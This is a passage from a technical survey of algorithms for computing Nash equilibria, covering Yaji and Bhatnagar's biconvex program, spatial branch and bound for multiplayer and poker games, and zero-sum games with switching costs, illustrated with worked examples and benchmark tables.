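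uⁱ(j, p) ≤ uⁱ(p) for every player i and every action j.

Here uⁱ(p) is player i's expected payoff when everyone follows their recommended actions, and uⁱ(j, p) is player i's expected payoff from always choosing j while the others follow theirs. In a correlated equilibrium, players also can't gain by deviating after hearing their recommended action. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false.

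For example, suppose that in a version of rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1 and a loss or tie is worth 0. The mediator picks each of the six outcomes without a tie with probability 1/6, so each player expects 1/2. A player who commits to rock wins only when the other player chooses scissors, which happens a third of the time. The mediator's distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the players' choices are not independent, because each chooses rock with probability 1/3 and they never both choose it.

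*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that coarse correlated equilibria can put all their weight on strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Suppose two players get 1 each if they name the same letter, A or B, and that each letter also has a marked version that lowers its user's payoff by c. The marked letters are strictly dominated. But if the mediator tells both players "marked A" half the time and "marked B" the other half, a player who follows earns 1 − c, while one who commits to the plain A in advance earns 1/2. For c up to 1/2, nobody gains by committing. A player who heard "marked A" before choosing would switch to the plain A, so this is not a correlated equilibrium.

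This cannot happen when p is a product. If the others choose independently of player i, committing to an action is the same as deviating to it. A coarse correlated equilibrium in which everyone chooses independently is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Yaji and Bhatnagar use this fact to construct their objective.

### The objective function

Let πⁱ be player i's mixed strategy and π the list of all the strategies. For an action profile a, let aᵢ be player i's action and a₋ᵢ the actions of the others. Let p(a₋ᵢ) be the total probability of a₋ᵢ under p, whatever player i does. The program is

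minimise V(π, p) = f(π, p) + C₁(p), where

f(π, p) = the sum, over all players i and profiles a, of [p(a) − πⁱ(aᵢ) p(a₋ᵢ)]²

C₁(p) = the sum, over all players i and actions j, of (max{uⁱ(j, p) − uⁱ(p), 0})².

The only constraints are that the probabilities in each πⁱ and in p are non-negative and add up to one. These constraints are linear, and none of them links π to p.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, C₁ is zero at the mediator's distribution. If both strategies in π are uniform, the products πⁱ(aᵢ)p(a₋ᵢ) are all 1/9. They differ from the mediator's probabilities by 1/18 at each of the six outcomes with a winner and by 1/9 at each of the three ties. The squares of these differences add up to 1/18 for each player, so V is 1/9 and the program does not classify this distribution as a Nash equilibrium.

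To see that V is zero exactly at the equilibria, start with f. If p is the product of the strategies, every bracket in f is zero. Conversely, suppose f is zero in a three-player game. The first player's brackets give

p(a₁, a₂, a₃) = π¹(a₁) p(a₂, a₃).

Adding up the second player's brackets over a₁ gives p(a₂, a₃) = π²(a₂) p(a₃). Adding up the third player's over a₁ and a₂ gives p(a₃) = π³(a₃), because the probabilities in p sum to one. Substituting these into each other shows that p is the product of the three strategies. The same steps work for any number of players.

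Neither f nor C₁ can be negative, so V is zero only if both are zero. When f is zero, p is a product and the gains in C₁ are the gains from deviating from π. C₁ is then zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, so the minimum of V is zero.

V is also convex in each block. Every bracket in f is linear in p when π is fixed, and affine in π when p is fixed. The square of such an expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. C₁ does not contain π, and it is convex in p because every gain is linear in p.

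The disadvantage is the size of p. With three players and three actions each, there are 9 individual probabilities and 27 joint ones. With ten players and two actions each, there are 20 individual probabilities and 1,024 joint ones. Although p is no larger than one player's payoff table, many large games have a compact description that doesn't list the whole table.

Yaji and Bhatnagar also give two variants. One replaces C₁ with C₂, which uses a player's gains from disobeying the mediator after hearing their own action. The other replaces C₁ with a function B(π, p), which compares each action's payoff with the payoff from πⁱ when the other players' actions follow p. All three objectives are zero exactly at the equilibria.

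### What a zero gradient proves

Yaji and Bhatnagar prove that if the gradient of V is zero at some point, then V is zero there too. This seems to imply that gradient descent always finds an equilibrium. Their proof relies on V being quadratic in p. Multiplying p by a number c multiplies every bracket and every gain by c, and therefore V by c². Shrinking p by 1% thus lowers V by about 2%. So unless V is zero, it has a nonzero slope in this direction, and its gradient cannot be zero.

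But a solver is not allowed to shrink p, because the entries of p must add up to one. The theorem shows that V would keep falling in a direction the constraints forbid. It does not rule out a feasible point where V is above zero and no feasible direction reduces it.

A function is called invex if all its stationary points, the points where its gradient is zero, are global minima. Yaji and Bhatnagar call V invex for this reason. Ben-Israel and Mond (1986), in *What is Invexity?*, note that a function with no stationary points at all is automatically invex. One of their examples is

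x³ + x − 10y³ − y,

whose slope in x is 3x² + 1 and so never zero. Now add the linear constraint x = y, with both variables between −1 and 1. The function becomes −9x³. Gradient descent from x = −1 slows down and stops at x = 0, although the function falls to −9 at x = 1.

For problems with constraints, Ben-Israel and Mond's sufficient condition is that the Lagrange function is invex. They stress that it may not be, even if the objective and every constraint are invex. Descent on V would need every KKT point to be a global optimum, a property that Bestuzheva and Hijazi (2017) call KT-invexity in *Invex Optimization Revisited*. They knew of no efficient way to check for it in general, even for problems with two variables.

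Yaji and Bhatnagar prove a weaker result about their algorithm. The algorithm moves π and p a small step against the gradient, projects each strategy and p back onto its set of valid probabilities, and repeats this with steps that shrink at a suitable rate. They show that V decreases along the continuous path that the algorithm approximates, and that the algorithm converges to the set of partial optima. They leave for future work the task of proving convergence to an equilibrium or finding a game where the algorithm converges to something else.

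### A local minimum that is not an equilibrium

Such games exist even with two players and two actions each. Suppose each player gets 1 if both choose A, 0.1 for choosing A when the other chooses B, and 0 for choosing B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A strictly dominates B, so (A, A) is the only equilibrium. Let s and t be the players' probabilities of choosing A, and let w, x, y and z be the joint probabilities of (A, A), (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B). Written out, the two parts of V are

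f = 2[(w − s(w + y))² + (x − s(x + z))² + (w − t(w + x))² + (y − t(y + z))²]

C₁ = (y + 0.1z)² + (x + 0.1z)².

The factor of 2 appears because a player's errors for A and B are always equal and opposite. Switching to B never brings a gain, so C₁ contains only the gains from switching to A.

V has a strict local minimum at about

s = t = 0.000025, w = 0.00498, x = y = 0, z = 0.99502,

where V is about 0.0199. Both players choose the dominated action almost all the time, and each could gain about 0.1 by switching.

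We can check the two blocks separately. With p fixed, the part of V that depends on s is 2[w²(1 − s)² + z²s²], which is smallest at s = w²/(w² + z²) = 0.000025. The same holds for t.

With π fixed, V is convex in p, so we only need to check that no small transfer of probability between outcomes lowers V. The table shows how fast V rises with each joint probability.

| Outcome | Probability | Slope of V |
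|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.00498 | 0.0398 |
| (A, B) | 0 | 0.1989 |
| (B, A) | 0 | 0.1989 |
| (B, B) | 0.99502 | 0.0398 |

Moving probability between (A, A) and (B, B) has no first-order effect on V, because the slopes are equal. Moving it from either of these to (A, B) or (B, A) raises V by about 0.159 per unit of probability. So p is optimal for this π, and the point is a partial optimum. The gradient is not zero, as the theorem requires. The slope at the two outcomes in use is 2V, so V would fall if all the probabilities could shrink together.

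The point is also a local minimum when π and p change together. Any small step that puts probability on (A, B) or (B, A) raises V at first order. The remaining steps change only s, t and the split between w and z. V curves upwards in these directions because its second derivatives are about 3.96 in s and in t and 8.04 in the split, and the mixed ones are at most 0.04 in absolute value.

The trap comes from the payoffs. If only one player moves from B to A, that player's gain from switching disappears, but the other's rises from 0.1 to 1. If both move at once, both gains shrink, but then p puts weight on (A, A) and (B, B) and none on the mixed outcomes, and f penalises this correlation. McKelvey's function v already has a strict local minimum at (B, B), with a value of 0.02. Adding the joint probabilities lowers this value only slightly.

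Alternate convex search ends in the trap from many starting points. Suppose it starts with both players choosing A with probability 0.2, and finds the best p and then the best π in each round. The probability of A falls to 0.141, 0.085 and 0.038 in the first three rounds, and below 0.0001 in the fourth. If both players start with probability 0.5, the probability rises to 0.527 in the first round and then continues towards 1, the equilibrium. When both players start with the same probability, the starting value that separates these two outcomes is between 0.43 and 0.44.

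A similar local minimum also exists if a player who chooses A alone gets 0.4 instead of 0.1. V is about 0.30 there, and each player could gain about 0.4 by switching.

The two variants of the program fail on the same game. When each player has only two actions, C₂ equals C₁, because committing to A changes a player's action only when the mediator recommends B. With B(π, p) in place of C₁, the program has a strict local minimum where p puts all its weight on (B, B) and both players choose A with probability 0.005. With p fixed there, each player's part of the objective is 2s² + 0.01(1 − s)², which is smallest at s = 0.02/4.02. With π fixed, moving probability from (B, B) to (A, B) or (B, A) raises the objective at a rate of about 0.158, and moving it to (A, A) at about 0.356. The objective at this minimum is again about 0.0199.

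Deleting dominated actions before the search would solve this game, but complexity theory gives a reason to expect traps in other games. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley et al., 2020) proves that the search problems solvable by gradient descent on a bounded set with linear constraints are exactly those in both PPAD and PLS. If descent on V always ended at an equilibrium, and points where it had nearly stopped were always close enough to one, then finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game would be in both classes. This problem is PPAD-complete, so PLS would contain all of PPAD, which nobody has proved.

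The positive value of V shows that the point is a trap, but 0.0199 is small enough that a solver with a loose tolerance could accept it.

### Four simulated games

Yaji and Bhatnagar ran their gradient descent on four small games, from a random starting point in each.

| Game | Size | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and 0 otherwise | 2 players, 3 actions | One, with uniform strategies |
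| Jordan's game | 3 players, 2 actions | One, with coin tosses |
| A game by Hart and Mas-Colell | 2 players, 3 actions | Two, one pure and one mixed |
| A game with payoff ties | 2 players, 2 actions | Infinitely many |

In all four, the strategies converged to an equilibrium and V approached zero. They saw the same in other versions of Jordan's game.

Two of these games are known to be difficult for simple learning rules. The rock-paper-scissors game is equivalent to one that Shapley used in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past actions. According to Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, almost all paths of the continuous version of this process in Shapley's game end up circling a hexagon instead of settling at the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell designed the third game to show that a class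 of algorithms doesn't converge.

Jordan's game is the only one of the four that needs the extra variables. The three players form a circle, and each receives a payoff of 1 for choosing a different action from the next player. Each payoff depends on only two players' choices, so even this game does not contain the products of three probabilities that the program was designed to handle.

The runs show that descent on V can find equilibria, including mixed ones, but they give little evidence of how often it fails. None of the four games has a strictly dominated action, and even in a game with a trap, descent from a single start can miss it, as it does from the coin tosses in the example above.

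### What GOP would cost

Yaji and Bhatnagar refer to Floudas and Visweswaran's GOP algorithm for a guarantee of global optimality, but they did not run it or any other global solver. The number of subproblems per iteration can double with every connected variable. With three players and three actions each, there can be up to 2⁹ = 512 subproblems per iteration if π is the x block, and up to 2²⁷, or about 134 million, if p is.

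With π as the x block, 512 subproblems sounds manageable, but they are in general not convex. Consider a single bracket of f, and write q for p(a₋ᵢ), r for πⁱ(aᵢ) and r̄ for the value of r in the last primal solution. GOP replaces (p(a) − rq)² with its tangent in r at r̄, which equals

(p(a) − rq)² − (r − r̄)²q².

GOP then sets r to 0 or 1 and minimises over p. The first term is convex in p but the second is concave, so a local method may stop at a local minimum above the global one, and its value would not be a valid lower bound. The slopes that divide the space into regions are also quadratic in p, so the regions have curved boundaries. If we swap the blocks, the slopes are quadratic in π and the boundaries are still curved.

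As with other biconvex functions, we can add variables until every nonconvex term is a product. Each bracket contains one product πⁱ(aᵢ)p(a₋ᵢ), so a game with three players and 27 profiles has 81 products. Replacing each product with a new variable makes the objective jointly convex but adds 81 bilinear equations, so the constraints are no longer linear. GOP allows such equations, and the amount of computation depends on which block contains the new variables.

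If we put the 81 products in the y block with p, only the nine probabilities in π are connected, the region boundaries are flat, and the 512 subproblems are convex. However, GOP then has to fix p and the products before it solves for π. For almost all such values, no π satisfies the equations, so most primal problems are infeasible and give no upper bound.

The other arrangement puts the new variables in the x block with p and makes π the y block. Every primal problem is then feasible, because any π has a matching set of products. The slopes for the new variables do not depend on π, so only the 27 joint probabilities are connected. Their boundaries are flat and all pass through the current π. Each player's probabilities add up to one, so π has only six free dimensions. The formula for flat boundaries through a common point therefore gives at most 167,364 regions instead of 134 million, and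 each requires only a linear program.

This is still a lot of computation for one iteration on a game with 27 action profiles. With four actions per player, there are 64 joint probabilities and nine free dimensions, and the upper limit on the number of regions rises to about 9 billion. The improved versions of GOP from the 1990s would solve fewer subproblems per iteration but would still have to work with a distribution over all the action profiles.

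### Penalising correlation in larger games

In many games, even storing p is impossible. The three-player version of Leduc poker, a small poker game used as a benchmark, has about 10⁴⁷² pure strategies per player, so p would need about 10¹⁴¹⁶ entries. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need to store p. Like Yaji and Bhatnagar's work, it uses the fact that a coarse correlated equilibrium without correlation is a Nash equilibrium.

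They start from regret minimisation, a family of learning algorithms in which each player shifts towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. The players' average joint play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, so in the limit it satisfies the condition that C₁ enforces. A neural network, trained on a set of similar games, steers the algorithm towards outcomes with little correlation. The training objective corresponds to f and measures how far the average joint play is from the product of the average strategies. It uses the probabilities of the ways the game can end, and there are far fewer of these than combinations of pure strategies.

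Sychrovský and colleagues prove that this measure limits the players' regret. If it is at most κ after T rounds, then no player can gain more than

2M√(2κ) plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T

by deviating from the average strategies, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value.

In Shapley's game, the averages of the correlated equilibrium form the Nash equilibrium because of the game's symmetry. Sychrovský and colleagues therefore changed the payoffs of one outcome by a random amount between 0 and 1/2. Within 16,384 rounds, the better of their two trained algorithms reached a regret of 10⁻⁵ or less in every game they tested, while the best untrained algorithm did so in a quarter. In three-player Leduc poker, the trained algorithm reached a regret of 0.001, compared with 0.004 for the best untrained one.

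The training does not guarantee that the correlation disappears. The algorithms no longer converged to an equilibrium when Sychrovský and colleagues tested them on versions of Shapley's game where the random change was negative instead of positive.

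## Spatial branch and bound for games with three or more players

Yaji and Bhatnagar kept the constraints linear by giving every action profile its own probability. Černý and colleagues instead use only the players' mixed strategies, for games with up to six players, and accept nonconvex constraints, which spatial branch and bound can also handle.

### Why a third player changes the problem

Suppose three housemates each choose between doing a chore and waiting for someone else to do it. Everyone gets 1 if at least one of them does it, and each housemate who does it loses 1/4. Let x, y and z be the probabilities that the first, second and third housemates wait. The first housemate's expected payoff is 3/4 from doing the chore and 1 − yz from waiting.

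Mangasarian and Stone's program requires v₁, the first player's best-response payoff, to be at least as high as the payoff from each action. With two players, these constraints are linear. Here, the constraint for waiting is v₁ ≥ 1 − yz, and the product yz makes the feasible set nonconvex. If the other two players never wait, v₁ = 1 is feasible, and if each waits with probability 1/2, v₁ = 3/4 is feasible. Halfway between these points, each waits with probability 1/4 and v₁ is 7/8, which violates the constraint because the payoff from waiting is 15/16.

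The program is not biconvex in the strategies either. If we divide three players into two blocks, two of them share a block, and the product of their probabilities appears in the third player's payoff. With n players, the payoff from an action contains products of n − 1 probabilities. A solver can break these down into products of two variables, but each new variable adds a nonconvex constraint such as w = yz.

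### Equilibrium as a complementarity problem

In an equilibrium, every action either has probability zero or is a best response. Černý and colleagues write this condition as a set of polynomial constraints. Let πⁱ(a) be the probability that player i chooses action a, and uⁱ(a) the expected payoff from a against the others' strategies. The constraints are

vⁱ ≥ uⁱ(a) and πⁱ(a)(vⁱ − uⁱ(a)) = 0 for every player i and action a,

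and each player's probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. At least one action has a positive probability, so it must pay exactly vⁱ. No action pays more, so vⁱ is the best-response payoff. Conditions like these, where the product of two non-negative numbers must be zero, are called complementarity constraints.

For the first housemate, the complementarity conditions are (1 − x)(v₁ − 3/4) = 0 and x(v₁ − 1 + yz) = 0. If all three wait with probability 1/2, then yz = 1/4 and both actions have a payoff of 3/4, so this is an equilibrium.

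The older mixed-integer version extends the two-player program of Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer, in which a binary variable forces either an action's probability or its shortfall vⁱ − uⁱ(a) to be zero. Černý and colleagues prove that the same equilibria are solutions of both versions.

### Earlier complete methods

In *Exclusion Method for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Games*, Berg and Sandholm (2017) presented what they believed was the first implemented algorithm that could find an ε-equilibrium of every game with more than two players, for any positive ε. The algorithm picks a region of the strategy space, tests whether it can rule out an equilibrium there, and splits the region if it cannot.

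A simple test of this kind shows that the chore game has no equilibrium in the region where y and z are at most 0.4 and x is at most 0.9. Waiting gives the first housemate a payoff of at least 0.84, which is more than 3/4, so in any equilibrium with such y and z the first housemate always waits. That means x = 1, which is outside the region.

Ganzfried (2020), in *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, instead gave the mixed-integer version to Gurobi, which had recently added a solver for nonconvex quadratic problems. He tested this on games with random payoffs, with a 900-second limit, and compared the average times with those Berg and Sandholm obtained on a similar computer.

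| Players | Actions each | Exclusion method | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 26 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 5 | 900 s (all timed out) | 0.86 s |
| 4 | 3 | 352 s | 1.35 s |
| 5 | 2 | 125 s | 0.12 s |
| 5 | 3 | 520 s | 608 s |

The mixed-integer program was far faster on all but the largest games. On those, it timed out on 58% of instances, compared with 46% for the exclusion method. One reason for the timeouts is the number of products. With n players and m actions each, the program needs (1 + m)ⁿ − 1 − mⁿ variables for the probabilities and their products. This is 210 variables for five players with two actions each, 780 for five players with three, and 70,992 for six players with six.

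In *Computing Optimal Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, Zhang, An and Subrahmanian (2023) looked for the best equilibrium instead of any equilibrium. In one of their examples, several groups independently protect a forest from illegal loggers and want the equilibrium that is worst for the loggers. Their algorithm, which Černý and colleagues call CMR, adds correlation plans to the mixed-integer program. A correlation plan gives a joint probability to each combination of actions by some of the players. Linear constraints tie these probabilities to the players' strategies, as in Ahmadi and Zhang's relaxation for two players.

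These constraints tighten the relaxation without removing any equilibria. Suppose two players each choose each of three actions with probability 1/3. All nine products should be 1/9. The McCormick inequalities apply to each product separately, so they allow all nine to be 0, or all nine to be 1/3. The correlation constraints require each row and column of the three-by-three table of products to add up to 1/3, which rules out both cases. Zhang, An and Subrahmanian also choose the plans so that the program needs fewer products. According to *Finding Optimal Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer Games via Correlation Plans* (2023), a short version of this work, the algorithm can be several orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method.

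### Minimising the largest violation

Černý and colleagues drop the yes-or-no variables. They also stop requiring the complementarity products to be zero, and minimise the largest of them instead:

minimise ϖ

subject to ϖ ≥ πⁱ(a)(vⁱ − uⁱ(a)), ϖ ≥ −πⁱ(a)(vⁱ − uⁱ(a)) and vⁱ ≥ uⁱ(a) for every player i and action a.

The probabilities must again be valid, and each vⁱ must lie between player i's lowest and highest payoffs. In the chore game, if all three housemates wait with probability 0.6, waiting gives a payoff of 0.64 and doing the chore gives 0.75, so the largest violation ϖ is 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.64) = 0.066. This violation is zero exactly at the equilibria, and a small ϖ limits every player's regret.

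Every strategy profile is now feasible, because we can set each vⁱ to the best-response payoff. This allows a search in two stages:

1. The solver KNITRO looks for a local minimum of ϖ with an interior-point method. Such a method keeps away from the edges of the feasible set by adding a penalty that rises steeply near them, and gradually reduces this penalty as it approaches a solution.
2. Gurobi runs spatial branch and bound, with the value of ϖ at the point that KNITRO found as its first upper bound.

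If the user stops the search early, the best point found so far is an approximate equilibrium with a known bound on its regret. In the mixed-integer version, every feasible point is an exact equilibrium, so the solver has no approximate solution to start from or return.

Černý and colleagues give three reasons to expect a smaller search tree than with the mixed-integer version. First, their program has fewer variables. For six players with six actions each, it has 36 probabilities and six payoffs besides ϖ, while the mixed-integer version has another 36 yes-or-no variables and 36 shortfalls. Second, the solver only has to split the ranges of continuous variables, not branch on yes-or-no choices too. Third, all the functions are smooth, so an interior-point method can quickly find a good feasible point, and the resulting upper bound prunes much of the tree.

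The saving in variables matters less because a solver that works with products of two variables adds thousands more to either version. The new program also needs the product of each action's probability and its shortfall, which the mixed-integer program avoids. However, two other comparisons favour continuous variables, and neither used a separate first stage.

*Multilinear Formulations for Computing a Nash Equilibrium of Multi-Player Games* (Fischer and Gupte, 2023) extends Mangasarian and Stone's program to n players and compares this continuous program with fourteen based on yes-or-no choices. With the solver BARON on five kinds of game, the continuous program was about 100 to 550 times faster than the best of the fourteen. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) reports a smaller difference between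 a complementarity program and Ganzfried's earlier mixed-integer one. On random games with three to five players, the complementarity program was 1.3 to 4.8 times faster.

### Why not random games?

Most earlier tests used games with random payoffs. Černý and colleagues consider these games uninformative because many have very simple equilibria. Suppose a game has n players with m actions each, and every payoff is an independent random number. A pure profile is an equilibrium if each player's action is the best of their m actions against the others' choices, which has probability 1/mⁿ. There are mⁿ pure profiles, so on average exactly one is an equilibrium.

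As m grows, the probability that a game has at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so a program can solve more than half of these games just by checking every pure profile. Černý and colleagues call the existence of a pure equilibrium "almost certain", which is too strong for a probability of 63%.

They found the same problem in five classes of game from the GAMUT collection. For games with up to six players and six actions, a simple program took at most two seconds to find the pure profile with the lowest regret. Only random graphical games regularly had nontrivial equilibria. Ganzfried's mixed-integer program took less than 0.03 seconds on average in each of nine GAMUT classes, including these five, but these times are weaker evidence of its performance because many of the games may have had pure equilibria.

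In a graphical game, each player is a node of a graph, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. Černý and colleagues used 96 random graphical games with five or six players and three to six actions per player. Their published plots show 30 games on complete graphs, where all players are neighbours, 30 on road networks, and 36 on small-world graphs, which have mostly local links and a few long-range ones.

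A graphical game on a complete graph has no more structure than a random game, so it should often have a pure equilibrium too. Černý and colleagues probably left out the games that had one, although they do not mention doing so. Their plots include complete-graph games of eight sizes with seeds from 1 to 10, but only 30 of the 80 possible games appear. That is 37.5%, close to the 37% of large random games that have no pure equilibrium. If they did leave those games out, the results apply to games that cannot be solved by checking the pure profiles, which is where a global solver is most useful.

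### The results

Besides the mixed-integer version and CMR, the comparison included ADIDAS, an incomplete method. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. ADIDAS starts from a version of the game in which players choose almost at random and gradually makes them respond more strongly to differences in payoff. At each stage, it uses gradient descent to reduce the players' average gain from deviating. In almost all games, this path leads to a single equilibrium.

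ADIDAS estimates its gradients from a sample of the payoffs, and these estimates are biased, so it may not converge to an equilibrium. However, it never has to store the whole game. Gemp and colleagues used it on games with up to seven players and 21 actions. The full payoff table of a game with seven players and 21 actions each has about 12.6 billion entries, which take up about 100 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. The computer that Černý and colleagues used had only 64 gigabytes of memory.

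All methods had one hour per game. The two-stage method used KNITRO 14.2 and Gurobi 12.

| Method | Complete? | Games solved | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer version in Gurobi | Yes | 19 | 77 |
| CMR | Yes | 20 | 76 |
| ADIDAS | No | 96, approximately | 0 |
| Two-stage method | Yes | 96 | 0 |

The two-stage method was faster than the other complete methods on almost every game, though CMR did better on several of the road networks. The two-stage method was also more accurate. Solutions from the mixed-integer version and CMR typically had a regret of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and the regret of the two-stage method was sometimes several orders of magnitude lower.

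Černý and colleagues also ran a version that stops once it is about as accurate as ADIDAS. This version was faster than ADIDAS on the smaller games and took about as long on games with six players and five or six actions. A complete method can therefore compete with a leading incomplete one on games of this size. The method still cannot solve much larger games because the solver needs the whole payoff table. They suggest using it to solve small subgames within an algorithm that adds actions step by step.

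### How much does the first stage do?

The experiment does not show how much of this success is due to branch and bound. The two-stage method was the only complete method that used KNITRO. Černý and colleagues report no runs of KNITRO alone or of Gurobi on the new program without a starting point.

This omission is important because of the form of the objective. The constraints require ϖ to be at least as large as each product and its negative. Even if a relaxation replaces the product with a new variable, these constraints together still force ϖ to be non-negative. The lower bound is therefore at least zero from the start, and it can't rise above zero because every game has an equilibrium. So if KNITRO returns a point where ϖ is zero to within the solver's tolerance, Gurobi doesn't need to search any further.

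Fischer and Gupte had a related difficulty when they used the sum of regrets as the objective. On small games, BARON found an equilibrium fairly quickly and then spent a long time proving that no point had a better value. They solved this by turning the objective into a constraint, so the solver could stop at the first feasible point. Their experience suggests that finding an equilibrium is often easier than proving that it is optimal, and that KNITRO may have solved many of the 96 games by itself.

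But local search can also fail badly. Gambit, a widely used software package for game theory, includes a method that minimises a function of the players' gains from deviating. Ganzfried reports that when Berg and Sandholm tested this method on the nine GAMUT classes with three players and three actions, it failed to reach a regret of 0.001 in 92% to 100% of games. Its runs averaged about a third of a second or less, so a more careful local search might do much better.

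The new objective can also have local minima that are not equilibria. In the two-player game from the previous section, A strictly dominates B, and each player gets 1 if both choose A and 0.1 for choosing A alone. When both choose B, ϖ is 0.1. If one player moves a small probability h from B to A, that player's violation falls by 0.1h, but the other's rises by 0.9h. If both players do this, both violations rise by about 0.8h. The profile (B, B) is therefore a local minimum. Adding a third player whose choices affect nobody gives a three-player game with the same local minimum.

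An interior-point method that ends there leaves both players with a regret of 0.1. Branch and bound will eventually find the equilibrium (A, A), which makes the two-stage method complete. Berg and Sandholm had already suggested a similar combination, in which a fast incomplete method runs first and their exclusion method takes over if it fails. CMR or the mixed-integer version could also be combined with a fast first stage, and this would be a fairer comparison for the two-stage method.

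### Games with hidden information

In poker and many other games, players move in turn without knowing everything that has happened. A pure strategy in such a game is a complete plan of play, and the list of these plans quickly becomes too long as the game grows. Three-player Kuhn poker uses only four cards and one round of betting, but each player has 16 situations in which to choose between two actions. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pure strategies per player and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ pure profiles.

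The sequence form avoids this list. It has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses those actions. At each decision point, the variables for the sequences that add one more action must sum to the variable for the sequence before it, so the constraints on each player's strategy are still linear. In Kuhn poker, each player needs only 33 variables.

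Ganzfried wrote the equilibrium conditions for three players in this form and gave the resulting complementarity problem to Gurobi. He first removed some dominated actions, such as calling a bet with the lowest card. Gurobi then found an equilibrium in 2.47 seconds, with a regret of about 10⁻¹⁷. The only Gambit method that succeeded follows a path of approximate equilibria, similar to the one ADIDAS is based on. It took 43 seconds and reached a regret of about 0.00002. On the full game, Gurobi found no solution in 24 hours, while the Gambit method returned one in 2 minutes and 34 seconds.

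Each complementarity constraint has the form xr = 0, where x is the probability of a sequence and r is its shortfall. To relax this constraint usefully, the McCormick inequalities need a finite upper bound on r. If r is at most R, they give Rx + r ≤ R. For example, if R = 6 and x = 1/2, r can be at most 3. The original program set no such bound, so its relaxation allowed any combination of x and r.

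*Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) proves that r never has to exceed the difference, R, between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. In Kuhn poker these payoffs are 4 and −2, so R is 6. The paper also derives bounds for the multipliers, whose role at each decision is similar to that of vⁱ. Černý and colleagues' program limits vⁱ in this way from the start.

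Ganzfried tested eight combinations of looser and tighter bounds on the full game. Gurobi found an equilibrium in under 17 seconds with each combination, but found none within the 300-second limit without the bounds. Tighter bounds did not always help. Gurobi took 0.64 seconds with only a simple bound on the multipliers, and adding the simple bound on the shortfalls increased this to 16.3 seconds. Each time comes from a single run on one game with one random seed, so the differences among the eight may be partly due to chance.

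The bounds also changed Gurobi's internal model. Without them, the model had 492 bilinear constraints and no yes-or-no variables. With a simple bound on either the shortfalls or the multipliers, it had 396 bilinear constraints and 96 yes-or-no variables. Gurobi had apparently replaced 96 constraints of the form xr = 0 with a choice between x = 0 and r = 0, which is possible only if r has a finite bound. The older mixed-integer version uses the same device. Yes-or-no variables are therefore not always a disadvantage, and the best formulation may depend on the game and the solver.

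## A zero-sum game in which changing action is costly

Two-player zero-sum games are normally easy to solve, but they can become NP-hard if one player is penalised for changing actions between rounds. *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs* (Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) formulates this problem as a bilinear program with linear constraints and presents a branch-and-bound method for it. The optimal value of this program is not known in advance, so a solver has to prove a lower bound to show that its answer is good.

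### The game without switching costs

Suppose that each night a guard watches either a bank or a shop, and a burglar breaks into one of them. The loss is 2 if the burglar breaks into the bank unguarded, 1 if the shop is broken into unguarded, and 0 otherwise. If the guard watches the bank with probability p, the expected loss is 2(1 − p) when the burglar chooses the bank and p when the burglar chooses the shop. The guard wants to minimise the larger of these, which is smallest when they are equal. This happens at p = 2/3, where the expected loss is 2/3.

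In general, let x be the guard's mixed strategy, and let the vector Aⱼ list the losses from each of the guard's actions when the attacker chooses action j. The guard's problem is the linear program

minimise v subject to v ≥ Aⱼ·x for every j, where x is a probability vector.

The attacker solves a similar program that maximises the smallest expected loss. By a theorem in Passacantando's lecture slides, *Noncooperative game theory*, two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when each solves its own player's problem. Neither program contains the other player's strategy, so no products of the two strategies appear. The two programs are duals of each other, and *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) studies this connection.

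### How switching costs change the problem

Now suppose that moving from action i to action j between rounds costs sᵢⱼ, and staying costs nothing. Liuzzi and colleagues assume that the guard draws every action independently from the same mixture x. Action i is then followed by action j with probability xᵢxⱼ, so the expected switching cost is xᵀSx, where the matrix S contains the costs. The new objective is

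αv + (1 − α)xᵀSx,

where the weight α is between 0 and 1. Dividing by α gives v + c·xᵀSx with c = (1 − α)/α. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, use this second form.

The switching cost xᵀSx is not convex. If the guard shifts probability t from action i to action j, the coefficient of t² in the cost is −(sᵢⱼ + sⱼᵢ). The cost is therefore strictly concave in t unless switching between the two actions is free in both directions.

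In the example, let each move between the bank and the shop cost c. The guard moves with probability 2p(1 − p), so the objective is

max{2(1 − p), p} + 2cp(1 − p).

This function is concave on either side of p = 2/3, so it can have local minima only at 0, 2/3 and 1.

| c | Objective at p = 2/3 | Objective at p = 1 | Local minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.800 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 0.933 | 1 | 2/3 and 1 |
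| 0.9 | 1.067 | 1 | 2/3 and 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.200 | 1 | 0, 2/3 and 1 |

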